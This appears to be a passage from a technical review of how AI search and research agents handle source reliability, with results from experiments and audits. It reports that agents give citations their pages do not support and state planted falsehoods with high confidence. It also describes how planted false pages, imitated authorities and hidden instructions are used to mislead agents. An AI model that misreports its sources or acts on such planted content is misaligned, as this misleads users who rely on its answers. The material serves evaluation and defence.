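Fine-tuning also requires access to the model, and the builder has to repeat it for each new model. It is easier to justify when used to fix a specific fault, such as the sensitivity to repetition that Schuster and colleagues reduced.

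### Changing the model's attention

When a language model writes a word, it draws on earlier words in proportion to numbers called attention weights. It has hundreds of components, called attention heads, that each compute their own weights. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, reduce the weights of words that come from low-rated pages. Their method first rescales the ratings:

adjusted rating = (rating − lowest rating) / (highest rating − lowest rating)

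It then multiplies each word's attention weight by the adjusted rating of its page and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. Words outside the pages, such as those in the question, keep a factor of 1.

The lowest-rated page always gets a factor of zero, even if it is nearly as good as the rest. For example, pages rated 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93 get factors of 1, 0.5 and 0. In the supplement example, all three blogs get zero. If every page has the same rating, the formula divides by zero, so the builder has to handle that case separately. The builder also has to invent a rating for any unrated page, and that rating can change the factors of all the others.

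CrAM changes only the attention heads that do most to spread false information. To find them, the researchers give the model a false document among true ones and measure the probability of the wrong answer. They then block one head's attention to the false document and measure again. CrAM changes the heads for which blocking lowers this probability most, on average, over 100 questions. Selecting heads matters because changing all of them in Llama 3 8B cut its accuracy from 64.4% to 51.5% on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

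Deng and colleagues also compared CrAM with labels and filtering. The table shows the percentage of TriviaQA questions that each model answered correctly when given four true documents and one false one, with ratings from GPT-3.5. The last row shows the results without the false document.

| Method | Qwen1.5 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings not used | 25.0 | 28.0 | 36.8 |
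| Labels in the prompt | 29.7 | 20.5 | 49.5 |
| Filtering | 49.5 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| CrAM | 52.1 | 56.2 | 62.2 |
| Four true documents only | 55.3 | 62.5 | 64.3 |

A simple filter provided most of the benefit, and CrAM added 1.8 to 4.5 points. The ratings may have been unusually good, because the true documents came from Wikipedia and the false ones were written like news articles, so GPT-3.5 could have told them apart by style.

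Deng and colleagues didn't test filtering with perfect ratings, but it would remove only the false document, so its scores would match the last row. With perfect ratings, CrAM scored 52.9%, 59.9% and 64.4%, which is no better overall than that row. On a second set of questions, it scored 1.5 to 4.7 points higher than using the four true documents alone, perhaps because some false articles named the right answer to deny it. Changing attention is therefore most useful when the ratings are too uncertain for the builder to risk deleting pages. It also requires control of the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell access to closed models don't usually give.

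### Rewarding good use of sources

Developers train many newer agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the agent's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The reward often depends only on the final answer, so an agent that guesses correctly from an unreliable page gets the same reward as one that checks a reliable page.

Several recent projects reward more than a correct answer, but few reward the use of reliable sources. *SOAR* (2026) describes its training as "source-aware", but by "sources" it means the search tool and the model's own memory. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards thorough reasoning, factual grounding and connections between pieces of evidence, regardless of who published the evidence.

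Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, come closer. They examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed an automatic check for correctness. A third of the answers cited several pages that shared one origin as if they were separate evidence. The researchers then trained a small model to grade answers with up to six checks in order:

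1. The main claim cites a relevant page.
2. At least two cited pages support it.
3. Those pages have independent origins.
4. The answer doesn't overlook a conflict between the sources.
5. It says which source holds which view or, if the sources agree, doesn't overstate their agreement.
6. If they conflict, it gives proper weight to authority, date and consistency.

An answer's grade is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. The reward is (grade − 1)/6, so an answer that first fails at the third check earns 0.33.

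Training Qwen3-8B with this reward raised its average grade on 512 questions from 2.83 to 4.19, as judged by a different model. The share of answers with a grade of 5 or more rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. The number of answers that failed the first check fell from 186 to 20, so much of the improvement came from the model learning to cite at all. Among the answers that passed the check, the average grade rose by much less, from 3.88 to 4.32.

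Source authority affects only the last check, and only when sources conflict, so the experiment gives little evidence of whether the model learned to prefer reliable publishers. The checks also don't measure whether an answer is true, and the researchers claim no gain in accuracy. The model always received a fixed set of pages, so it couldn't learn to search for better ones.

The method still needs ratings, since each page comes with an authority level. If those levels are wrong, the model will learn the mistake, which is harder to find there than in a list. Training the answering model took five servers, one of them for grading, and about 300,000 grading calls. The researchers also had to construct most of their examples of conflict, because only 21 of the 256 real answers had reached the checks on how an answer handles conflict.

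### A separate model for vetting

A separate model can examine each page before the main model combines the pages. This could help because the models that Pradhan and Goley tested relied on statistics that they could recognise as faulty when they reviewed them on their own. The vetting model needs instructions on what to check but no rating list, so it can assess sites that no list covers. This requires an extra model call for each page or batch of pages.

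*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested a low-compute form of reliability rating on 120 yes-or-no questions about subjects such as medicine and current affairs. In a single call, a model scored ten pages from their web addresses alone, and only the highest-scoring pages were used to answer the question. Qwen3-14B answered 58.3% of the questions correctly with all ten pages, 51.7% with only the page it rated most relevant, and 76.7% with only the page it rated most authoritative. Across five models, keeping only the page rated most authoritative raised accuracy by 6 to 18 percentage points.

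The test suited this method because the researchers picked subjects on which minor sites often mislead people, and mixed prominent and obscure sites. The result could reverse on questions that only a specialist had answered. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of authority can underrate a respected academic blog.

They also found that showing the model text from the pages usually made its authority scores worse when it compared several sites at once. But they measured authority by PageRank, which a page's text is unlikely to reveal and which had little to do with accuracy in the Google study. A vetting model that looks for errors should therefore still read the page.

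When a vetting model is wrong, the main model will probably repeat the mistake. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, agents answered questions about long documents with the help of a second model's report. When the report contained a false claim, the agents adopted it 94.7% of the time. Passing on the relevant passage with the verdict would at least let the main model check the verdict against it.

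### Matching the method to the use

Builders can combine these methods, for example by reranking pages and then labelling the ones that remain. But each step applies the same rating, so an undeserved low rating counts against a page more than once.

| Use | Method | What it needs | If a rating is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow service with well-checked sources | Filtering | Ratings and a threshold | The agent loses good pages or admits bad ones |
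| A broad search that returns too many pages to read | Reranking, with places reserved for the most relevant pages | Ratings on a scale that suits the similarity scores | Specialist pages may drop out of the top results |
| A closed model that the builder can't change | Two or three levels of label, with instructions to verify | Ratings and a few extra words per page | The model can still judge the text |
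| An open model with uncertain ratings | Attention changes | Control of the model's calculations and about 200 test questions | The lowest-rated page loses most of its influence |
| A company's own model, used on a large scale | Fine-tuning or rewards | Thousands of examples and a training run for each model | The model may learn the mistake |
| An important question with few pages, or with unrated specialist sites | Separate vetting | An extra model call per page or batch | The vetting model supplies a rating, but the main model may repeat its errors |

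## Handling false pages that look reliable

The methods so far assume that a page comes from the publisher it appears to come from. But someone who wants to influence an agent's answers can make a false page look like the work of a regulator, a university or a newspaper.

### Why weighting by authority invites imitation

The more weight agents give to a sign of authority, the more a faker gains by copying it. In the supplement example, the regulator's reliability of 0.95 gives it a log-odds weight of 2.94. Suppose 5% of the pages that look like a regulator's are imitations, and all of them are wrong about the claim. A page that looks like a regulator's is then right 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the time, which lowers its weight to 2.23. Three independent blogs, with a combined weight of 2.54, would now outweigh it. An agent that kept using 2.94 would give every imitation the weight of a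 real regulator's page.

Some signs of reliability are harder to fake than others. Anyone can type an institute's name at the top of a page or lay out a text like a journal article. A web address is harder to fake because only one owner can hold it at a time. Agents should therefore rate the address rather than the name on the page. A long record of accurate statements is the hardest sign to fake, though a patient faker can still build one.

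For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), testers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. The chatbot attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. A high rating for *Le Point* would have made this error worse, but a search of the magazine's own site would probably have exposed it.

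### One false article among thousands

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) measured how far one false article can mislead an agent that also has access to many true ones. They had GPT-5 write four imaginary worlds, with 77 websites and 15,476 articles in total, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Six OpenAI models answered 587 questions about these worlds, ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with a false article at the top of the first result list. The true articles remained available, and the models could use their search and reading tools for up to 100 rounds.

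| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with one false article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition.

The agents hardly searched more when their sources conflicted. GPT-5 used its tools 6.45 times per question with ordinary results and 6.61 times when the results included the false article. The models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell, so a user couldn't have relied on it to spot wrong answers.

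In one example, four articles put the maximum fine under an imaginary law at $2.5 million, and the false article put it at $8.7 million. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and gave the false figure with 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still chose the wrong figure. The false article read like a conspiracy blog, but it cited an invented study and gave exact numbers. The prompt had warned the models that some articles might contain fabrications and told them to compare several sources.

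To check that the questions were answerable, Shah and Ozgur gave 50 of them, from one world, to people using the same search tool. They got 98% right with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. They answered each question in both conditions, with other questions in between, so some may have remembered an answer from the first time. The test shows that a careful reader can find the truth in these worlds, but it is too small for a precise comparison with the models.

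### False documents in long reports

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested DeerFlow and WebThinker, two open-source agents that write long reports using the real web, with three models each. For each of 100 research tasks, they had a model invent a false conclusion, such as that a chemistry program has a feature it doesn't have, and write documents supporting it. They added these documents to the agents' search results without publishing them. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it just mentioned it.

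No report endorsed the false conclusion when the false documents were absent, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. Adding more made little difference, as the average was 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. One reason may be that few other pages contradicted the first document, since people rarely write that a program lacks a feature nobody had thought of.

The researchers also varied the documents' apparent publisher and style. They repeated these tests on Google's Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as local files while it searched the web as usual. The table shows how often reports adopted the false conclusion when up to three false documents were available.

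| Style and apparent publisher | Open-source agents | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog post, high authority | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high authority | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high authority | 37.5% | 28% |

The institutions were invented, so the agents gave weight to impressive names that had no track record. Style influenced the open-source agents more than the publisher's apparent authority did. But the styles also differed in length and detail, so a paper may have persuaded agents partly because it seemed to contain more evidence.

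Gemini Deep Research was influenced much more by authority. It almost ignored papers from obscure sources but adopted the conclusions of impressive-sounding ones more than half the time. Giving more weight to authority therefore protects an agent against an amateur only if the amateur doesn't invent a more impressive name. Gemini may also have trusted files supplied by the user more than web pages with the same text.

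The researchers had asked five models with search tools to check each document, and kept only the 5,933 that all five judged misleading. The five included all three models used in the open-source agents, so those three could recognise the documents as misleading. Yet they often missed the fault while writing a report, much like the models in Pradhan and Goley's test. The experiment also left out any false document that fooled at least one of the five models, and such documents might do more harm.

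### Whether the top position matters

Shah and Ozgur suggest that agents rely too much on the first search result, but they tested the article only in that position, so they can't tell whether it would have done less harm further down. Zhu and colleagues varied the position and found little effect. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of cases when the documents were at the front of the list, 65.5% when they were spread through it and 64.5% when they were at the back.

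A third experiment supports the same conclusion. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) added one unreliable page to real Google results for 300 questions. The page contained misinformation, advertising, biased or harmful content, or hidden instructions to the model. With GPT-4.1-mini, the page had its intended effect in 94.6% of answers when it came first, 90.1% in the middle and 90.5% last.

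The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. A false page at the top of the results is enough to mislead an agent, but one lower down can also mislead it. Rank still determines whether a page appears in the results, and it may matter more for an agent that reads only a few of the pages listed. In the SafeSearch experiment, the model received the contents of every result, so it could not skip the last one.

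Reranking therefore stops a false page only if the page drops out of what the model reads. Otherwise the agent has to check it.

### Late evidence does the most harm

Zhu and colleagues also varied when the false documents arrived, and this had the largest effect of anything they tested.

| When the documents arrived | Average | DeerFlow | WebThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search results | 40.5% | 53.3% | 27.7% |
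| During later searches | 44.2% | 49.7% | 38.7% |
| In the last results before writing | 85.5% | 83.3% | 87.7% |

The late documents were at the end of the last result list, which is more evidence that rank matters little. The middle figure may be too low, because those documents appeared only if they matched one of the agent's later searches. Comparing the first and last searches looks fairer, since the researchers added the documents directly to those result lists.

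An agent that reads a false claim early can still find sources that contradict or displace it. WebThinker seems to benefit most from this. It splits the task into narrower searches and compresses what it reads, so an early document can drop out of its notes. When the false document appeared just before the agent began writing, WebThinker did slightly worse than DeerFlow. So its advantage with early documents probably came from the research that followed rather than from better judgement of the document.

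The SafeSearch experiments support this explanation. When an agent had to search exactly three times, an unreliable page did more harm in the third search than in the first. With the page in the first search, GPT-4.1-mini passed on the page's message in 49.9% of answers when it had to search three times and 36.7% when it had to search nine times. When it was free to stop early, the figure stayed near 74% even if it was allowed nine searches, so allowing more searches doesn't help if the agent doesn't use them.

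### When to verify

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. In the first, they prompted the agent to treat what it found as unverified and to base its conclusions only on primary sources or on reliable sources that didn't repeat each other. In the second, another agent running on the same model checked the finished report, searching for evidence on each important claim and correcting or removing claims that failed.

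| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion, lowest to highest of three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Verification prompt | 37–57% |
| Final check | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Every defence helped every model, but none solved the problem. For Intern-S1-Pro, the weakest of the three models on a general index of ability, combining the prompt and the check was worse (62%) than using the prompt alone (57%) or the check alone (58%).

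The likely reason is that the checking agent searched the same pages as the first agent, including the false ones. It could find the page that had misled the first agent and take it as confirmation. A builder could reduce this risk by giving the checking agent a list of the pages behind each claim and requiring it to find support elsewhere. Using a different search engine might also help, though a false page can easily appear in both sets of results.

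Warnings were less effective in the SafeSearch tests than in those by Zhu and colleagues. A reminder that some websites might be unreliable barely reduced the harm. Having GPT-4.1-mini vet each page before the agent saw it cut the harm roughly in half, although the model caught only 44.2% of the unreliable pages. The longer prompt used by Zhu and colleagues may have worked better because it included instructions for handling unverified claims, not just a warning that they exist.

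These results suggest that the agent should check a source as soon as it changes the agent's conclusion, before its claim goes into the notes without its context. They also suggest that if the last search changed the conclusion, the agent should run at least one more search on the claim responsible before it starts writing. In the supplement example, if a paper from an unfamiliar institute appears in the last round and reports a large benefit, the agent should look up the institute, the trial's registration and any response from other researchers. If it has no budget left, it should report the paper as unconfirmed and keep its earlier conclusion.

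Zhu and colleagues likewise recommend verifying throughout the research, but didn't test this. Continuous checking would take more resources, and a checker that is too strict will reject real discoveries, which also start out with a single source. Their experiment measured only false conclusions, so it can't show how many true ones the defences removed.

### How much a stronger model helps

The choice of model made a very large difference in the SafeSearch tests. The unreliable page had its intended effect in 90.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers when the model received a single set of results, but in only 4.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's when that model could run its own searches. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions, because Dong, Guo and colleagues kept only test cases that had already fooled Qwen3-8B, a small model.

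GPT-5 also did well on SafeSearch, with 18.4% on a single set of results and 5.0% with its own searches, even though it did very poorly in the imaginary worlds. This is partly because the SafeSearch total includes hidden instructions, which GPT-5 resisted well. For misinformation alone, its rate on a single set of results was 35.6%. The rest of the difference probably comes from background knowledge. On the real web, a model can often detect claims that conflict with its background knowledge, but it has none about an invented world.

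The researchers examined summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning to find the source of this resistance. By their counts, the false page misled it in 15% of the runs where the model discussed whether its sources were credible and in 35% of those where it didn't. This doesn't prove that the discussion helped, since the model may discuss credibility mainly when a page is easy to doubt.

The paper also reports that the page succeeded in 151 of the 178 runs where the model did not reflect on the search results. That would bring the total to 274 successes, but the paper's other two tallies of the same runs give 150. Two entries in the table were probably swapped. If so, the page succeeded in 27 of the 178 runs, and reflecting on the results made no clear difference.

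### Data voids

A data void is a subject on which there are few reliable pages, so whoever writes about it has little competition. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, recounts how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that the journalist was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion, a lie invented to prove a point. Presumably nobody else had written about the journalist's eating record, so no page contradicted the claim. It would have been much harder to convince a chatbot that the same journalist had won the Tour de France, because many reliable pages list the winners.

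The Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin material in many languages, raises the same problem on a larger scale. One explanation for why this propaganda turns up in chatbots' answers is that its volume could sway models through their training or their search results. Another, the data-void explanation, is that such pages matter mainly where reliable publishers have written little. If volume alone were enough, chatbots should often repeat propaganda even about well-covered events.

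NPR's test fits the data-void explanation better, though it didn't single out this network. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often.

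NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories, so AI tools could do worse on more obscure ones. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher who found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The number of questionable sources may therefore also matter.

Publishing a correction doesn't always help, even when the problem is a data void. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after the charity wrote about the claims. A correction only helps if the agent finds it and gives it enough weight. Wack and other researchers found that including fact checks in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers, but users who ask before the next model comes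 out don't benefit.

An agent can sometimes treat a lack of other coverage as evidence against a claim. Suppose other pages would fail to mention an eating champion's titles 5% of the time if the titles were real and 95% of the time if they were invented. Finding no other mention then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, which exactly cancels the support of a source rated 0.95. A lack of coverage is much weaker evidence against a rare side effect of a new supplement. If other pages would fail to mention the side effect 80% of the time even if it were real, and 95% of the time if it weren't, the ratio is only 0.84. The agent should ask who else would have written about the claim if it were true. If nobody would have, it should report that the claim rests on a single source.

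An agent can detect many invented institutions by looking for evidence of them outside their own websites. A real research centre is usually mentioned elsewhere, such as in a parent university's staff list or in papers by people who work at other institutions. If an agent finds no such evidence, it should not rate the centre as highly as a university, however good the centre's paper looks.

### Scam shops

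Shopping has many data voids, and the people who fill them can profit directly. In September 2026, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about where to buy products from 151 brands. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026), about 9% of the 6,795 answers contained a risky address, meaning a shop impersonating a brand, a seller of suspected counterfeits, or an abandoned site. The share was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

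These figures count every mention, even a warning. Among the answers with a risky address, 57% recommended the site as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned against it, so about one in twenty of all answers recommended a risky site. Podqi sells protection against counterfeiters, so it gains from a worrying result, and it used prepared questions rather than real purchases. The share of answers with a risky address fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of tests in the same month, so any single figure may quickly go out of date.

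The errors were most common where reliable information was scarce. Risky addresses appeared about twice as often for smaller brands as for well-known ones. They appeared in 16% of answers about international delivery and regional sites, and the chatbots sometimes invented a regional shop for a brand that had none. Perplexity described one unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its products were genuine.

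The security company Netcraft found a lower rate, perhaps because it asked only about large companies. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 answers to questions about the login pages of major banks and retail brands. Malicious links are also a narrower category than Podqi's risky sites, which include sellers of knock-offs and sites that no longer work.

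When a shop closes, searches for it may no longer lead to a genuine site. In *ChatGPT Caught Recommending "Products" That Are Just Scams*, Landymore reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT recommending clones of well-known brands' defunct websites. A scammer can also buy an abandoned web address and inherit any good rating attached to it. An agent that relies on such ratings should check whether the site has recently changed owner or purpose.

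Some models handle these traps far better than others. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes 6,156 simulated Christmas shopping trips by nine models. Overall, the models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, but Claude Opus never did. An agent that can spend money needs this resistance more than one that only writes reports, because it may pay before anyone reads its reasoning.

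An agent can usually check whether a shop is official on the brand's main website, which normally lists regional shops and authorised sellers. The agent should reach that website through an address it has confirmed independently, then follow the links from there to the shops. If the shop it found isn't listed, the agent shouldn't call it official, however professional the shop's site looks.

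## Checking citations and showing readers how strong the sources are

An agent can avoid every fake page and still misreport the genuine ones. A reliability rating of 0.95 for the regulator doesn't help if the regulator's review doesn't contain what the answer attributes to it. The agent or a second model should therefore check the answer against the pages it cites before showing it to the reader. The reader then needs to know which claims passed the check, where the sources disagree and how reliable each source is.

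### The checking procedure

The checker starts by splitting the answer into claims that can be true or false on their own. Suppose an agent cites the regulator's review for this sentence: "A review of eight trials found that the supplement does not lower blood pressure in people over 65." The sentence makes three claims, about the number of trials, the result and the patients. In the running example all the patients were under 50, so the review supports the first two claims and contradicts the third. A checker that judged the sentence as a whole would either accept a serious error or reject two correct claims.

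Next, the checker opens the cited page, looks for the passage that bears on each claim and copies it into a record. This matters because a model can label a claim as supported without having found a passage that supports it. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) make their judge model quote the supporting passages and try again if a quotation doesn't appear word for word in the text.

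The checker then records whether the page supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. If the page contradicts the claim, the agent can usually use the page to correct it. If the page doesn't address the claim, the claim often came from another page or from the model's memory, so the agent should look for a page that supports it and, if there is none, delete the claim or mark it as unsourced. Many audits label both cases "unsupported", which hides which repair is needed. The checker should mark a page that won't open separately, as "not checked". In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) couldn't retrieve about 15% of the addresses they tried, because of paywalls or missing pages.

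Many sentences have no citation of their own but depend on an earlier sentence that has one. If an answer cites a trial and continues "The effect disappeared after a year", the second sentence needs checking against the same trial. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) have a model trace each sentence back to the ones it depends on and check it against their citations as well as its own. They also found that checking claims about the same page in groups of 20, rather than one at a time, cut the cost by 72% and raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, from 87.25 to 91.61.

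A judge model does better with narrow questions like these than when asked for an overall score. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) found that when leading models rated reports on a scale such as 0 to 10, their ratings agreed with human judgements less than 60% of the time. Once a model had formed a good general impression of a report, it rarely looked for errors.

### Working links and unsupported claims

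*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) reports a test of this kind on 14 models, using 130 research questions from two existing collections. Each model wrote cited reports as part of the same search agent. The researchers then checked whether each link opened and whether the page was on the right subject and supported the claim. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
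|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Every leading model's links worked at least 94% of the time, but the linked pages supported the claims 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A reader who clicks a link and sees a page on the right subject has therefore learned little about whether it supports the claim. Newer models weren't consistently better, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below its predecessor and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2. Two of the three open models tested had lower support rates than any leading model, and all three produced a report with citations in only 17% to 40% of attempts.

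Support also fell as the agent did more research. The researchers tested two models with different limits on the number of tool calls, such as searches.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, which makes models mix up facts from different pages. That is plausible, but a longer search may also lead the agent to make more specific claims, which are harder to support. The scoring rules may contribute too, because a citation at the end of a passage counts for every uncited sentence before it. If longer searches produce longer passages between citations, more sentences will fail because they are checked against a page that the agent never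 meant to cite for them.

The samples seem to be small. Each model may have answered only 30 questions, because all the success rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, such as 96.7%, which 130 questions can't produce. In the test of search depth, the smallest counts that fit GPT-5.4's percentages are 11 supported citations out of 14 with two calls and 20 out of 120 with 150 calls. Even with so few citations, a fall of 62 percentage points is far too large to be chance. Claude's fall of 22 points is less certain, though its score declined at almost every step.

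The judge was a language model, which the team adjusted after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. They don't report how often it agreed with people afterwards. The judge gave a claim zero if the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain, so the scores probably understate support somewhat. The relevance check used only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. The team doesn't mention this limit for the support check, but if it applied there too, a claim taken from page 30 of a regulator's review would have counted as unsupported.

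Finally, the researchers built the agent themselves and told it how to cite and how much to search. Their percentages are for models running in that agent and may not hold for products such as ChatGPT's deep research, where the company controls the search and the citation format.

### Why audits give such different percentages

Other audits give figures from 7% to over 90%, and much of that range comes from what they count. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues ran 303 questions through public AI products in August 2025 and filled in two grids for each answer. One grid shows which sources each statement cites, and the other shows which of the listed sources actually support it. Among other measures, they calculate:

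citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports / all relevant statements

GPT-5's deep research mode did well on both measures, with a citation accuracy of 79.1% and 12.5% of relevant statements unsupported. Perplexity's deep research mode had a citation accuracy of 58.0%, but 97.5% of its relevant statements were unsupported. Both figures can be correct only if most of its accurate citations were for statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant to the question, such as background. The paper also gives two values for Gemini's accuracy, 50.3% and 40.3%, so its exact numbers may be unreliable.

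Hirsch and colleagues' study, published in August 2026, found the same gap between citations and statements within a single system. On 50 questions, Nvidia's open-source agent AI-Q had a citation precision of 87.6%, which measures how good the citations are, but a citation recall of 64.5%. Recall is the share of sentences needing a citation whose citations support them, so a sentence with no citation counts as a failure. An agent can raise its precision by citing only its safest claims, but that will lower its recall. The most extreme case is in *DREAM* (2026), where the open agent Tongyi Deep Research scored 55 for factuality but about 1 for citations, mainly because it rarely attached sources to its claims.

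Some audits test only whether cited links work. In one from April 2026, Rao and colleagues found that across ten models and agents, 5% to 18% of links did not work, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. Giving three models a tool to check their own links brought the share of confirmed broken links below 1%, so this problem is largely fixable. But the tool can't detect a working link to the wrong page.

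*DRACO* (2026), a test that the AI search company Perplexity built from its users' requests, comes closer to measuring the choice of sources. For each of 100 tasks, experts wrote roughly five citation criteria, such as whether the answer cites the right primary documents. A report could lose points for citing a news story instead of the company's filing, even if every citation supported its sentence. Systems earned 42% to 65% of the available points, and Perplexity's own product scored highest.

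The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of system. In DRACO, Perplexity's best system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. The top places in the ranking stayed the same, but OpenAI's o3 agent and Claude Opus 4.5 swapped places depending on the judge, although the paper describes the ranking as stable. In DeepTRACE, the judge's verdicts on whether sources supported claims had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators.

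Products also change, and audits use different questions. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model extract each statement and its link, merge duplicates, and judge whether the page supported the statement. Perplexity's research agent scored 90.2% on this test and Gemini's scored 81.4%, both far above their citation accuracy in DeepTRACE a few months later. OpenAI's scored 78.0%, close to its DeepTRACE figure, although a newer model had replaced the one Du and colleagues tested.

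| Audit | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Claims that the cited page supports | 39–77% for leading models |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citations whose source supports the statement | 31–79% for five research modes and one search mode |
| Du and colleagues | Distinct pairs of statement and link in which the page supports the statement | 78–90% for research agents |
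| *DRACO* | Weighted expert criteria for citations | 42–65% |
| Rao and colleagues | Addresses that work | 82–95% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences needing a citation whose citations support them | 7–59% for three open agents |

In an earlier test, from March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of 1,600 queries wrong. The test measured how well the tools identified sources, so the figure doesn't show that citations have improved since. *DRBench Pro* (2026) notes that comparisons between benchmarks have to allow for differences in settings, model versions and definitions. A builder will learn more from running the same audit before and after each change to an agent.

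### Finding where the errors start

A builder can't tell from a low score what to repair. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through three open agents that each divide the work among several parts. In two of them, the parts run on different models. Searchers summarise pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The method compares each part's output with its input, then follows an unsupported sentence back to the part that introduced the error.

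On 20 questions, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports started with the orchestrator, although it made fewer mistakes per sentence than the researchers did. About 31% of all the final errors were hallucinations, claims that nothing in the input supported. In the rest, the information was in the input, but the agent had relied on uncited notes, left out the citation or cited too few of the pages involved. Agents with low recall can need quite different fixes. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations. MS-Agent mostly needed to keep track of its citations, and it sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the pages behind them.

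Short extracts copied from a single page were the most dependable material in AI-Q. Mistakes appeared in 3.8% of them, compared with 70.8% of the sentences in the researchers' notes. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving the orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes, which raised recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised recall almost as much, to 69.6%. The standard errors on recall are three to four points, so either recall gain could be partly luck, but both changes take little work and neither made the reports noticeably worse.

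The judge in this study gave the same verdict as human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. That is good enough for finding the weakest part of a system, but a builder shouldn't delete a claim from an important report based only on the judge's verdict.

### From support to truth

Citation support and source reliability can be combined in one estimate. If the two are independent,

share of claims both supported and true = support × reliability

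With 48% support, about GPT-5.4's score, and sources that are right 70% of the time, 0.48 × 0.7 gives about 34%.

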